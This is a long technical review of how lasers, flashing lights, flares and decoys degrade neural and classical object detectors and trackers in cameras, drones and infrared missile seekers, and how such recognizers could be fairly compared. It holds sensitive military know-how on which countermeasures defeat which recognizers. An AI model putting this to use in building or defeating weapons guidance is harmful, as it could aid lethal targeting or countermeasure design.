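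In an outdoor test, the researchers drove a car with a dashboard camera towards the patch at 5 km/h, with the laser about 50 m from the car. The headline success rate of 91.9% averages the results for hiding real objects and creating false ones, and it counts only the best 50 consecutive frames of each video. For false objects detected by Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 50% in the best 50 frames to 25% in the best 100 and about 17% in the best 150. Each percentage amounts to 25 successful frames, less than a second of video. A car might brake in that time, but a seeker that continues along the predicted path could be unaffected by the interruption.

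In another series of runs, Liu and colleagues counted all usable frames as the car approached. As its speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100% to 84% for hiding objects and from 85% to 52% for creating them. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on the camera. The fastest run yielded only 25 usable frames, so its percentages are rough.

They also tried each patch on networks it was not made for. The table gives the success rates in the best 50 frames, with hiding first and creating second.

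| Patch made for | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100% / 50% | 76% / 20% | 98% / 26% |
| YOLOv3 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 14% |
| YOLOv5 | 100% / 0% | 68% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Hiding objects worked fairly well whichever network the patch was made for. Creating false objects usually worked only when the patch was made for the network under attack, and patches made for either version of YOLO never produced a false object in Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues attribute the ease of hiding to the laser's colour, because green light destroys the red of a stop sign. Any bright green light would do some of that damage, so ordinary dazzle probably accounts for a good deal of the hiding.

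Brightness had a similar effect in a stationary test, where the laser's stripe came out brighter on an iPhone than on the dashboard camera. On the iPhone, the laser still hid an object from YOLOv3 in 98% of the frames counted, but it created one in 23%, compared with 97% on the dashboard camera. It seems to take little knowledge of the camera or the network to destroy information, but a lot to make the network report a chosen object. A defender who doesn't know a missile's software, which Caplan takes to be normal, is therefore more likely to hide a target from it than to make it report a chosen false one. The building that was mistaken for a train is consistent with this, because nobody had chosen a train as the false target.

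### Drones in the laboratory and in flight

*Assessing Laser Dazzling Effects on UAV Cameras and Collision Avoidance* (2024), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, adds the problem of aiming at a flying drone, which bench tests avoid. The researchers tested commercially available drones in the laboratory and outdoors. In the field, they mounted a green laser either on a hand-held weapon frame or on a tripod with a camera, which an operator turned by hand to follow the drone. The scenarios covered surveillance, attacks and flight around obstacles.

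A drone that stops or strays under laser light has not necessarily failed to recognize anything. If a pilot steers by the drone's video, dazzle can make the picture impossible for the pilot to interpret, without any neural network being involved. Collision avoidance needs distances, which many drones calculate by comparing the views of two cameras. Glare can disrupt that comparison even if a recognizer would still identify the obstacle.

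The Belgian researchers present their work as first results on the potential vulnerability of drones. The work supports studying dazzle as a defence against drones, but it doesn't give a detection rate for a known network.

A commercial test came closer to testing recognition. In July 2026, the laser company NUBURU announced results from an indoor trial at the Italian firm Tekne, with two types of drone and distances of up to about 100 m. In one scenario, a drone had to detect and track a person, who approached to within about 20 m without being detected. NUBURU says its laser completely suppressed the drones' optical sensors and that the effect was consistent in every configuration.

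This is a vendor's claim, and the announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it. It doesn't identify the drones, their cameras or the detection software, and it doesn't give the number of runs or how close the person could get with the laser off. Without that last figure, readers can't credit the 20 m to the laser, because a weak detector might have missed the person anyway. NUBURU also had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was trying to buy 70% of Tekne, and it said the tests strengthened the case for the purchase.

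NUBURU believes the data can support estimates for distances of kilometres. The beam's optics may well be predictable that far, but aiming is harder, and the hall test didn't assess it at such distances. Cameras are also harder to saturate in daylight than indoors because their exposures are shorter. NUBURU cautions that results under controlled conditions don't represent performance in any particular customer's environment.

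### Flashing lights and tracking over time

A seeker has to detect its target in frame after frame, and the best evidence on how a detector's confidence changes over time comes from research on emergency vehicles. Their flashing lights, though not lasers, cause lens flare around the vehicle that the network has to detect. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied these lights in *PaniCar* after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with the driver-assistance system engaged hit parked emergency vehicles.

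The researchers mounted such lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with seven driver-assistance cameras and a phone. They then ran YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet on the recordings. All four detectors were trained on the same large collection of everyday photographs. In a video from a Tesla's front camera, the detectors recognized the car with a steady confidence above 0.9 while the lights were off. Once the lights came on, the confidence fluctuated and repeatedly fell below 0.4 in YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In two frames chosen for comparison, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

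A further measurement links the fluctuation to the lights. In one recording, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, and a light sensor pointed at the same lamps also registered a peak at about 1.3 flashes per second. With the lamps off, neither the detectors' confidence nor the sensor signal showed a peak at that rate.

The type of lamp made a large difference. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN detected the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With red and blue lights, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Confidence was also lower in darker surroundings. In ten recordings made from daylight into darkness with the lights on, the lowest confidence of Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in the dark. Daylight probably helps by strengthening the light reflected from the car and shortening the exposure.

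These results show that added light can make several current types of detector lose a large, nearby object that is still partly visible. They don't explain the Tesla crashes, because Feldman and colleagues had no access to the cars' software, which they acknowledge may behave differently from the detectors they tested. The confidence values also don't apply to lasers, because a laser spot differs in shape and colour from a row of lamps.

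Feldman and colleagues also tested whether tracking could compensate for the lost detections. They added three trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN. All three link boxes between frames, so they depend on the detector to supply usable boxes. Confidence fell in much the same way with the trackers as without them, and the team concluded that tracking doesn't compensate for the lost detections.

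That conclusion may be too broad. The camera in this test recorded 24 frames per second, so one cycle of the lights lasted about 18 frames. If the car is undetectable for half of each cycle, the tracker has to predict its position for about nine frames, which is often possible when the target moves steadily. A tracker might therefore keep following the right car while the detector's confidence is low, and a plot of confidence wouldn't show this. A more informative measure would be the time each tracker spent on the right car, on the wrong object or on nothing.

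If a learned tracker searches for a stored crop of the target and updates that crop during dazzling, it may drift towards the glare, as a classical template tracker can. Feldman and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because their trackers start from detection boxes.

### Infrared cameras and newer networks

All the camera tests described here used visible light. No published experiment appears to have run a neural detector on mid-wave or long-wave infrared images from a camera exposed to a real laser. The closest infrared studies, by Lewis and colleagues and by the team that used a carbon dioxide laser, measured the laser's effect with template matching instead.

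Some visible-light failures should carry over to infrared better than others. In both kinds of image, a saturated spot hides the target and adds a strong rim, so missed targets and false edges are likely. Colour damage can't occur in a single-channel thermal image. Many cooled infrared arrays expose all their pixels at once, so they don't produce rolling-shutter stripes. Thermal targets often have little internal detail, so a network may depend more on their outline, which a bright rim disturbs. Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect of these differences.

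The tested networks are also becoming outdated. The newest detector in the laser tests, YOLOv5, dates from 2020, and the newest in the flashing-light study, YOLOv9, dates from 2024. Many recent trackers use transformers, networks that can compare every part of an image directly with every other part. There appears to be no published laser test of these trackers in visible or infrared light. These comparisons could help a tracker recognize a target whose middle is hidden, but they could also let glare far from the target affect the match.

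As a first test, researchers could run current detectors and trackers on the infrared images recorded for template matching, which already contain real dazzle, without a new laser experiment. They would first have to train the networks on clean images of the same targets. Otherwise, a failure under laser light might only mean that the target's silhouette was unfamiliar.

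## Neural recognizers against flares and decoys

A dazzling laser spoils the image of the target, while a flare usually leaves most of that image intact and adds a second hot object. The recognizer then has to detect both objects and identify which is the target. If it locates both perfectly but swaps their labels, it guides the missile to the flare.

### Shape, heat and motion

An aircraft has wings and a tail, and a ship has a long hull with a superstructure, whereas a flare is a compact bright source with a trail. An aircraft's engine parts are much hotter than its skin, while a flare is hottest in the middle and fades outwards. Over several frames, the flare slows down and falls behind the aircraft. A neural network doesn't need these differences written as rules, but it may learn to rely on other differences that happen to separate the training images.

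Shape helps only if the target covers enough pixels. On a 128 × 128 pixel array with a 4° field of view, a 15 m aircraft seen from the side spans about 27 pixels at 1 km but fewer than 5 at 6 km. At 6 km, lens blur can make a flare a few pixels wide too, and enlarging the image adds no detail.

The heat pattern disappears when the pixels saturate. A flare and the aircraft's hot engine parts may both saturate every pixel they cover, and they then appear as flat white patches that differ only in outline.

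A single-frame detector such as YOLOv3 can't use motion by itself. A program has to link its bounding boxes across frames or feed the network several frames at once, and it has to correct for the seeker's turning.

Just after release, the flare and the aircraft overlap in the image and form one bright object. When the missile approaches from directly behind, the flare falls back towards it, so the overlap can last longer than from the side. If the recognizer's only labels are "aircraft" and "flare", neither is right for the combined object.

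Flare designers try to remove the remaining differences. *Study on intelligent counter-countermeasures of infrared imaging air-to-air missiles* (Lu, Liang and Jia, 2021), a review from the China Airborne Missile Academy, lists the infrared features that each type of flare uses and the checks that work against it.

| Flare | Features it uses | Checks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium and Teflon | Energy | Sudden change in energy or direction, colour |
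| Aerodynamic or propelled | Energy, movement | Sudden change in energy, colour |
| Spectrally matched | Energy, spectrum | Sudden change in energy or direction |
| Spatially distributed | Energy, spectrum, shape | Sudden change in direction |

At least one check for a sudden change still works against each type of flare in the table, but these checks require comparing frames. The colour check needs only one frame but requires two wavelength bands. A network that processes single frames from a single-band camera therefore cannot use any of the listed checks. It has to rely on shape and heat pattern, and spatially distributed flares, which spread their heat over a larger area, already imitate shape.

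### From stored examples to convolutional networks

Early work on flare rejection used probabilistic neural networks. Such a network stores each training image as a list of measured features, with one neuron per image. It then scores a new object by its similarity to the stored examples of each class:

score = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

x holds the new object's features, xᵢ holds those of stored example i, n is the number of examples in the class, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The recognizer assigns the object to the class with the higher score.

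Suppose elongation is the only feature. The stored flares have elongations of 1.0 and 1.2, the stored aircraft have 2.8 and 3.2, and σ is 0.5. A new object with an elongation of 1.6 scores 0.61 as a flare and 0.03 as an aircraft, so the network classifies it as a flare.

Storing every training example in a network takes memory and computing time. Researchers working on aircraft and flares removed 97.7% of the neurons from such a network, and it still had a success rate of 93.5%. Their method also ranked the training images by how well they represented their class, so an engineer could inspect the examples behind a decision, which is easier than inspecting a modern network's weights.

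The same example shows why unfamiliar decoys are dangerous. Suppose a new decoy produces a long burning streak with an elongation of 6. Its aircraft score is only about 0.00000008, but its flare score is more than a trillion times smaller, so the network classifies it as an aircraft even though it resembles nothing in the training data.

A well-designed program could detect that both scores are close to zero. Many later classifiers remove this warning by converting their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. If "aircraft" and "flare" are the only options, an unfamiliar object can still be classified as an aircraft with a probability of 99%.

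In the early 2010s, Gray and colleagues developed a tracker for anti-ship missiles that combined a small neural network with hand-written steps. According to Westlake, a brightness threshold turned hot regions into white silhouettes, and the program reduced each silhouette to six numbers describing its shape. The network then labelled each silhouette "ship" or "decoy", and the tracker aimed at the centre of the largest object labelled "ship".

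The tracker was 99.3% effective against conventional decoys in CounterSim, an engagement simulator from the decoy manufacturer Chemring Countermeasures. Optimizing the brightness and launch conditions of the simulated decoys cut its effectiveness to 42%.

Westlake attributes the drop mainly to the thresholding step, which relies on the ship being hotter than everything around it and merges objects that overlap. In the simulations, overlapping ships became one large silhouette, which the network classified as a decoy and rejected. That classification may have been reasonable, since the merged silhouette didn't look like a ship. Thresholding had already removed the information needed to separate the objects.

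A figure for decoys in general may also come from the 42%. If the tracker succeeds in 42% of engagements, the decoys succeed in 58%, the upper end of the 35–58% range that Westlake gives for modern infrared decoys. He cites the same source for both, so part of that range probably describes this simulated tracker rather than missiles in service.

A convolutional network works from the image itself, so it doesn't depend on a silhouette, but the first attempts to use one on infrared images of ships went badly. In 2017, researchers combined the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on everyday photographs, with a conventional classifier. The combination couldn't compete with methods that used hand-designed features. The suspected causes were too few training images and distortion from resizing the images.

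### Aircraft among flares

*Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023), an article in an IEEE magazine, applies convolutional filters to aircraft and flares in simulated air combat. The missile starts 6 km from the aircraft, and the aircraft releases decoys 12 times. The article's wording links a 0.5-second interval to the missiles, but this is probably the time between decoy releases. If so, the releases span 5.5 seconds. The simulations cover 24 directions of missile approach, spaced 15° apart around the aircraft.

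The researchers cropped aircraft from the simulated seeker images as positive examples and flares as negative examples. The program scales each crop to 64 by 64 pixels and applies two layers of filters, which it derives from the main patterns of variation in the training images without using the labels. A separate classification stage then distinguishes aircraft from flares.

Covering 24 directions is a strength, because an aircraft looks very different from behind than from the side. Rescaling is more questionable, because it removes the difference in size between a small flare and a larger aircraft. It also stretches a distant aircraft a few pixels long into a smooth blur, much like an enlarged flare. The article describes the difference between the filtered images of aircraft and flares as obvious, but this is a judgement by eye, which is weaker evidence than a count of correct decisions.

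A good score on single objects is a poor guide to performance over a whole engagement. A recognizer that rejected each flare with a probability of 93.5% would reject all of 12 flares only 45% of the time if its errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because flares of the same type look alike. A network may therefore reject nearly all the flares in one engagement and accept several in the next, and an average over single images would not show this.

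Hand-written methods are a strong baseline for neural recognizers. *Anti-Interference Aircraft-Tracking Method in Infrared Imagery* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a tracker for scenes with decoys that uses no neural network. It divides the image into candidate regions, compares each region's brightness and structure with a stored model of the aircraft, and follows the closest match. A sudden change in match quality indicates that something may be hiding the aircraft.

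They compared it with the older method it builds on. In tracking, precision usually means the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box lies within a set distance of the target's true centre, which differs from a detector's precision. The success score measures how well the tracker's box matches the true one.

| Search method | Description of the target | Precision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
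| Nearby positions, step of 1 | Brightness | 0.389 | 0.280 |
| Nearby positions, step of 5 | Brightness | 0.446 | 0.302 |
| Candidate regions | Brightness | 0.937 | 0.770 |
| Candidate regions | Brightness and structure | 0.952 | 0.878 |

Almost all the gain in precision came from the change in search method. The richer description added only 0.015, though it noticeably improved the bounding boxes. The search method probably mattered more because a search through nearby positions can drift from the aircraft onto a flare, while candidate regions separate the two. Like the failure of Gray and colleagues' tracker, this suggests that separating the objects can matter more than the classifier that labels them.

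The same group turned to learned features in *Learning to Track Aircraft in Infrared Imagery* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The data were six synthetic sequences (2,304 frames) and four real ones (8,832 frames). The best tracker trained a small network on the aircraft during tracking and added the network's features to ECO, an existing tracker. The table gives selected results.

| Tracker | Features | Updates its model | Precision | Overlap |
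|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO with online learning | Network trained during tracking | Yes | 0.932 | 0.834 |
| ECO | Pretrained network | Yes | 0.898 | 0.764 |
| TLD | Simple brightness patterns | Yes | 0.841 | 0.434 |
| KCF | Edge directions | Yes | 0.668 | 0.348 |
| SiamFC | Pretrained network | No | 0.643 | 0.471 |
| SiamRPN | Pretrained network | No | 0.638 | 0.448 |

The neural trackers SiamFC and SiamRPN, which search each frame for a stored crop of the target, had lower precision than two trackers without neural networks. This may be partly because SiamFC and SiamRPN never update the crop, even though the aircraft changes in size and angle. ECO, which also uses a pretrained network but keeps updating its model, did much better.

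These scores cover aircraft tracking in general, and the table doesn't separate frames with flares from those without. Flares could change the ranking, because a tracker that learns during the flight could learn the flare's appearance while the flare covers the aircraft, as happens when a classical template drifts. SiamFC avoids this error because it never updates its crop. The 0.932 also isn't comparable to the hand-written tracker's 0.952, because they come from different experiments.

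### A cluttered harbour without decoys

Westlake trained YOLOv3 on synthetic ships and real photographs and achieved an F-score of 0.945, the strongest published result here on real infrared images. This score doesn't measure resistance to decoys.

The test sequence has 940 frames from a long-wave camera overlooking the approach to the British naval base at Devonport. It shows a Belgian frigate passing through the harbour to open water. Westlake lists a rocky shore, a navigation buoy, reflections on the water, buildings and a cloudy sky as clutter. He mentions no flare, smoke or jammer, and he leaves adding countermeasures to the training images for future work.

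An early conference poster from the project, *Deep Learning Techniques for Missile Seeker Automatic Target Recognition* (Westlake, 2020), described the aim as significantly improving seekers in the presence of both clutter and soft-kill countermeasures, such as decoys. The thesis provides good evidence on clutter. Its F-score combines a recall of 0.907 with a precision of 0.986. If each frame contains one ship, that corresponds to about 853 correct detections, 87 missed ships and 12 false detections.

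Clutter is a reasonable first test because a network that mistakes buildings for ships would probably fail against decoys too. But buildings don't burn, appear suddenly or drift away from the ship, and they aren't designed to attract missiles, so the false detections can't be used to estimate how often the network would choose a decoy.

The training images also leave the network poorly prepared for decoys. Each synthetic image contains a single ship, so Westlake doesn't expect good results when ships overlap. A burning cloud in front of a ship poses much the same problem.

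The temperature scale is another obstacle. The synthetic images represent temperatures from 0 to 100 °C as brightness values from 0 to 255, and the program that converts the real images sets anything above 100 °C to 255. This suits a ship's hull, but the hottest parts of a burning decoy would become a uniform white patch. The network would lose most of the heat pattern that might distinguish the decoy from a hot funnel.

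The best score also depended on matching the added photographs to the harbour sequence's average brightness and contrast. A missile's designers wouldn't have these values for a future attack, and a large flare would change both as soon as it ignited.

### One simulator for training and test

Recordings of missiles approaching aircraft that release flares are rare and often secret, so researchers simulate them. A simulator can produce thousands of labelled engagements, but its flares all follow the same equations. If it draws every flare as a smooth, symmetrical patch, a network can learn to reject only such patches. The network would then score almost perfectly on new images from that simulator but might accept a real flare with a ragged trail as the target.

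Much of the evidence on decoys comes from simulation. Gray and colleagues developed their classifiers using 11,520 ship images generated in CounterSim, and they evaluated the tracker in the same simulator. The images show only four ships, with a uniform sea and sky. The aircraft and flares in the IEEE magazine article also come from simulated engagements, so a score on that data would measure performance in the simulation.

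The drop from 99.3% to 42% is still informative because it occurred within one simulator. Real decoys and a real sensor could cause further losses that no test in CounterSim would reveal. Westlake's F-score of 0.198 with plain synthetic training images and no decoys suggests how large those losses could be.

In one naval simulator, the developers compared their model of a decoy flare with infrared measurements of the real one and refined how the burning particles spread. The simulated flare changed so much that they had to overhaul the simulated tracker's method for detecting flares and finding the ship again. That method was hand-written, but a network trained on the old flares would probably have had similar trouble.

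How much a test shows depends on what the researchers keep out of the training data.

| Kept out of training | What a good score would show |
|---|---|
| Random frames | The network recognizes near-copies of its training images |
| Whole engagements | It copes with new flight paths |
| One type of decoy | It rejects decoys that it hasn't learned |
| A second simulator | It doesn't depend on how one simulator draws flares |
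| Real recordings | It works with real flares and a real sensor |

Splitting video frames at random between the training and test sets is the weakest way to test a recognizer, because consecutive frames are almost identical. At 50 frames per second, a training frame and a test frame may be only a fiftieth of a second apart.

Recognizers should be tested separately on unfamiliar decoys. The optimized decoys in CounterSim are the closest these studies come to such a test, since their brightness and launch conditions differed from those of the conventional decoys. But they weren't a new type, and the thresholding step caused most of the damage, so the result doesn't show how a convolutional network would respond to a decoy it hadn't been trained on.

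The material for such a test has existed since at least 2009, when *Algorithms for the categorization and identification of IR military signatures* sorted flares from earlier trials into seven categories according to what produced their radiation, such as hot gases or glowing solids. Researchers could train a network on six categories, test it on the seventh and repeat this for each category. A large drop in performance on one category would reveal a decoy type that the network can't handle, which an average over all seven would hide. The paper also notes that aircraft and flares don't have unique infrared signatures, so some overlap between the two may be unavoidable.

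Recent work on small infrared targets faces a similar shortage of real data. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), a survey, reports that large collections of long-range infrared images are still relatively scarce. The largest one it lists has 142,727 frames, about 72% of them simulated. A later survey, *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), includes MIST, a new airborne dataset with artificial moving targets inserted into real backgrounds. Real backgrounds make the images more varied, but a network could still learn to recognize traces of the insertion instead of the target.

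Research on drone detection has begun to address the problem of shared data. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares performance across datasets, which can reveal when a network depends on the peculiarities of one dataset. *AVID* (2026) pairs visible and infrared images of tiny birds and drones and adds simulated disturbances. Distinguishing a distant bird from a drone resembles flare rejection in that both objects may cover only a few pixels. Flares are harder to reject than birds, though, because their designers can study a recognizer's errors and change the next flare accordingly.

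## Whether learned and classical recognizers fail differently

If all of a ship's pixels are saturated in every available frame, neither a classical nor a learned recognizer can recover the ship from those pixels. Both can use only cues outside the saturated area, such as the ship's wake or the shape of the glare.

Learned and classical recognizers can therefore differ only when part of the information survives. The way they work suggests five possible differences. No published study appears to have tested these differences by running both kinds of recognizer on the same images from a laser-dazzled infrared camera, so most of the evidence comes from separate experiments.

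### Gradual pull and sudden loss

A centroid tracker aims at the average position of the bright pixels, weighted by brightness, so a flare pulls its aim point away gradually. A learned detector accepts or rejects whole boxes. As glare increases, its box can stay on a ship until the score drops below the threshold, then disappear. If a decoy's box then has the highest score, the aim point jumps to the decoy.

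The sharp drops in confidence that Feldman and colleagues recorded under flashing emergency lights would make a learned recognizer lose its target suddenly. But classical trackers can also fail suddenly. A template tracker jumps when a different position becomes the best match for the template, and a centroid tracker with a brightness threshold has nothing to average if no pixel passes the threshold. In the tests in *Learning to Track Aircraft in Infrared Imagery*, TLD, which uses simple brightness patterns, lost the aircraft in one frame and found it again in the next. Neural detectors can also fail gradually, with the box sliding as glare covers one end of the target.

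The difference is therefore between methods that average and methods that select, and both learned and classical recognizers include methods that select. It still matters to a seeker because a missing box is an obvious warning and the program can coast through a short gap, whereas a centroid drifting towards a flare gives a plausible position in every frame.

The output of newer detectors may also jump less often. *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025) notes that YOLOv10 doesn't need the usual step that removes duplicate boxes. In older versions, a small change in score could make that step delete the correct box.

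### Partly hidden targets

A network can recognize a ship from its bow and superstructure while glare hides the rest. A simple template match may fail once a streak covers part of the target, but other hand-written methods can also work from parts. The tracker in *Anti-Interference Aircraft-Tracking Method in Infrared Imagery* groups the aircraft's pixels into patches, such as the hot engine, the rear fuselage and the heated skin. It then multiplies each patch's distance from the patches' common centre by the angle, in radians, to the next patch.

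These values describe the aircraft's layout. When a decoy partly covered the aircraft in a simulated image, brightness alone could not identify the aircraft, but brightness and layout together could. When a decoy covered the main part of the aircraft, their patches looked alike and the tracker drifted to the decoy. The network's advantage is that nobody has to decide beforehand which parts matter, but nobody has measured how much more of the target can be covered before it fails.

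Glare elsewhere in the frame should affect learned and classical recognizers more differently. A normalized correlation score depends only on the pixels under the template, so a laser spot 100 pixels away can't change the target's score unless it also changes the exposure or adds haze. Otherwise, the spot can mislead the tracker only by producing a better match somewhere else. A deep network's score depends on a much wider area, so a distant spot can change the target's score even when no laser light falls on the target's pixels.

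The size of this effect is unknown. In the rangefinder experiment reported in *SoK*, the reference stop sign kept its score even though the laser caused errors elsewhere in the picture.

### Effects missing from the training images

Normalized cross-correlation cancels any uniform change in gain and offset. A network has no such guarantee and has to learn most of its tolerance to such changes from examples.

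A network can also learn the wrong feature. Westlake describes a classifier that learned to identify three classes of frigate from synthetic infrared images. It identified the Adelaide class only because the computer model of that ship was worse than the other two.

Classical recognizers also lose accuracy when conditions change. Westlake cites a ship recognizer by Alves, Herman and Rowe that achieved an F-score of 87% on synthetic silhouettes but only 70% on real examples. The clearer difference is that engineers can often calculate a written rule's limit in advance but have to find a network's by testing.

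Training can also create a weakness. *Explaining and verifying the robustness* (2022) describes Siamese trackers, such as SiamFC, in which a network receives both a stored picture of the target and the area to search. Training on large video collections makes the network tolerant of changes in the target's shape, but this tolerance also makes a similar-looking decoy harder to reject.

### Confidence scores and correlation peaks

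A correlation peak measures how closely part of the image resembles the stored picture of one particular target, while a detector's confidence measures how strongly the image suggests any object of a learned class. A decoy that looks like ships in general can therefore get a high confidence score even if it hardly resembles the ship in the previous frame.

Confidence can also hide the early effects of glare. Many detectors convert a raw score z into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

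p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

| Raw score | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 |

If glare lowers the raw score from 6 to 4, the confidence drops by less than 0.02. An equal drop in the raw score from 2 to 0 lowers the confidence by 0.38. A program that monitors only confidence may therefore get little warning before the detection fails.

The height of a correlation peak isn't a reliable warning either, because a decoy can produce a peak just as high. *Aerial Infrared Object Tracking* (2021) uses a measure of the whole map of correlation scores, the average peak-to-correlation energy (APCE):

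APCE = (F_max − F_min)² / mean of (F − F_min)²

F is the score at each position, and F_max and F_min are the highest and lowest scores. A map of 100 positions with one score of 0.8, one of 0 and the rest at 0.1 has an APCE of about 40. If a decoy adds a second peak of 0.8, the highest score doesn't change, but the APCE falls to about 28. The algorithm then decides whether to update its model, match image features again or restart from a separate detector. But if the tracker has already switched completely to the decoy, the map has a single peak again and the APCE returns to about 40.

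The experiments don't clearly favour either measure. Confidence stayed high for the rangefinder's false train but often collapsed under flashing lights. Correlation fell in the carbon dioxide laser experiment, but the false edges in Durécu and colleagues' experiment still matched the reference symbol. No one calculated both measures on the same frames in these experiments, so the idea that confidence stays high where a correlation peak would fall is supported only by a sound mechanism and a few examples.

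The contrast is also weaker for Siamese trackers, because their scores measure similarity to a stored target, even though a network calculates them.

### When the tracker learns the glare

Other trackers that update their model of the target can drift as template trackers do, whether or not they use a neural network. A correlation-filter tracker repeatedly adjusts a filter to separate the target from its surroundings, so if the box contains a flare, the filter learns the flare as part of the target. A network that keeps training during the flight can make the same error when it updates its weights.

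In *Anti-Interference Aircraft-Tracking Method in Infrared Imagery*, most of the trackers followed the aircraft in simulated scenes without interference but drifted to the decoys once the aircraft released them. Contamination of the stored model is one likely cause. The paper's method checks for it by measuring the distance between the model and the best match in each frame, where a larger distance means a worse match.

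Suppose the last four distances were 10, 12, 11 and 13. Their mean is 11.5 and their variance is 1.25. If the next distance is 20, its squared difference from the mean is about 72, far above the variance, so the tracker treats the aircraft as covered. It then keeps separate models of the covered and uncovered aircraft, and restores the uncovered one when the distance returns to normal.

The check works best when the aircraft's appearance changes slowly. A sharp turn can also raise the distance suddenly, so the simulations limited the aircraft's manoeuvres. A restored picture becomes outdated as the missile approaches. A missile 3 km from the aircraft and closing at 600 m per second is 1.8 km away after two seconds, so the aircraft appears two-thirds larger than in the stored picture.

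Learned trackers need similar precautions. The tracker in *Twofold Structured Features-Based Siamese Network for Infrared Target Tracking* (2023) updates several templates to limit drift when a target's appearance changes. SiamFC and SiamRPN never update their templates, which avoids contamination, but they drifted in the aircraft tests because the aircraft's appearance changed.

Of the five proposed differences, contamination has the best evidence, which suggests that learned and classical recognizers are similar in this respect. However, most of that evidence comes from simulated decoys, and no comparable test shows how quickly each kind of recognizer incorporates a laser spot into its model of the target.

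### Both kinds on the same thermal video

General tracking benchmarks run different trackers on the same thermal video, but they don't test countermeasures. The table shows selected results from the VOT-TIR 2015 benchmark, as reported in *SMTT* (2025). Overlap measures how well the tracker's box fits the target, and the failure score reflects how often the tracker loses the target.

| Tracker | Method | Overlap | Failure score (lower is better) |
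|---|---|---|---|
| SRDCF | Correlation filter | 0.62 | 3.06 |
| ECO-deep | Correlation filter with network features | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| SiamFC | Siamese network | 0.60 | 4.10 |
| SiamRPN | Siamese network | 0.63 | 2.53 |
| TransT | Transformer | 0.77 | 2.75 |

The transformer's boxes were clearly better, but it lost the target somewhat more often than ECO-deep. For a missile, a lost target is worse than a loose box. SRDCF, the only tracker in the table without network features, had fewer failures than SiamFC but more than the other three. Small differences are weak evidence, because SiamFC's failure score drops to 0.59 in the 2017 benchmark even though its combined score gets worse.

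*A comparison study of deep visual tracking on infrared imagery* (Vujasinović, Becker and colleagues, 2019) compared traditional and neural trackers on the same thermal recordings made at sea and examined the sequences that caused difficulties. It focused on surveillance, where targets don't usually release decoys.

Comparisons on flare-filled images are rarer. In one experiment, a convolutional recognizer for aircraft and flares identified about 94% of the objects, with 584 false alarms in 24,465 images. Its recognition rate was higher than those of four other methods, including a support vector machine (an older kind of trained classifier) and a method that combined several features. The training and test images were all simulated, so the result favours the convolutional method for flares of that kind but is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

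*Learning to Track Aircraft in Infrared Imagery* provides a more controlled test because it compares different features within an otherwise similar tracker. With hand-designed edge features alone, the tracker began to drift when a decoy appeared. After its network had trained on shifted copies of the aircraft from the first frame, the tracker stayed on the aircraft. This is good evidence that learned features can help, though it comes from only one example on synthetic images.

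### How much the algorithm matters

That example supports the view that learned and classical recognizers differ greatly. Zhao (2021), in *A Unified Approach for Tracking UAVs in Infrared*, likewise attributes the lower accuracy of traditional correlation filters to their lack of robust features. A plain centroid tracker can't use shape, while a network might still recognize the wings when a flare touches the aircraft in the image. With enough usable pixels, better recognition could determine whether the missile follows the aircraft or the flare.

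The argument for the sensor and the search area starts with the same aircraft study, where HCFT and ECO both used features from a pretrained network but had precisions of 0.741 and 0.898. Their overlap scores differed more, at 0.377 and 0.764. Replacing the pretrained features with ones learned during tracking raised precision by only 0.007 in HCFT's framework and 0.034 in ECO's. The rest of the tracker therefore made more difference than the source of its features. This fits the same group's earlier study, in which the search method accounted for almost all the gain in precision.

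Designers of learned trackers also add many components around the network. The tracker in *SiamSTA Spatio Temporal Attention Based Siamese Tracker for Tracking UAVs* (Huang, 2021) searches only near the drone's last position. If it loses the drone, it uses a correlation filter, a classical component, to search the whole frame for movement. Zhao's tracker estimates the camera's own motion and has separate modules for finding a lost target and updating the model. These additions would bring little benefit if learned features were enough.

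Whether the sensor or the recognizer matters more probably depends on the countermeasure. Under a strong, steady laser, the lens, exposure and pixel capacity determine how much of the target survives in the image, so the sensor should matter more. Caplan's case against laser jamming also starts from the information left in the image. If a flare appears beside an aircraft but leaves its image intact, a better recognizer has more chance to use that information, though it still can't find an aircraft outside its search area.

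Measurements so far suggest that learned and classical recognizers fail differently more because of their search methods than because of their features. But the clearest figures come from one research group and mostly from simulated aircraft, and no experiment has varied the sensor, the search area and the recognizer separately.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Westlake says direct comparison requires shared training data, a common test set and impartial testing. He considers these unlikely for infrared anti-ship seekers because of security concerns, and recommends published code, full documentation and reproducible tests instead. Existing test sets are also small, typically fewer than 200 images.

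For countermeasures, a tester would also have to control several parts of the program around the recognizer.

| Hold equal | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Sensor and image scaling | One program receives images in which rescaling has already erased a faint target |
| Search area | A wider gate admits more decoys, while a narrow one may lose a fast target |
| Motion prediction and re-detection | The recognizer gets credit for successful coasting |
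| Training and tuning data | One program benefits from having learned the test's flares or glare |
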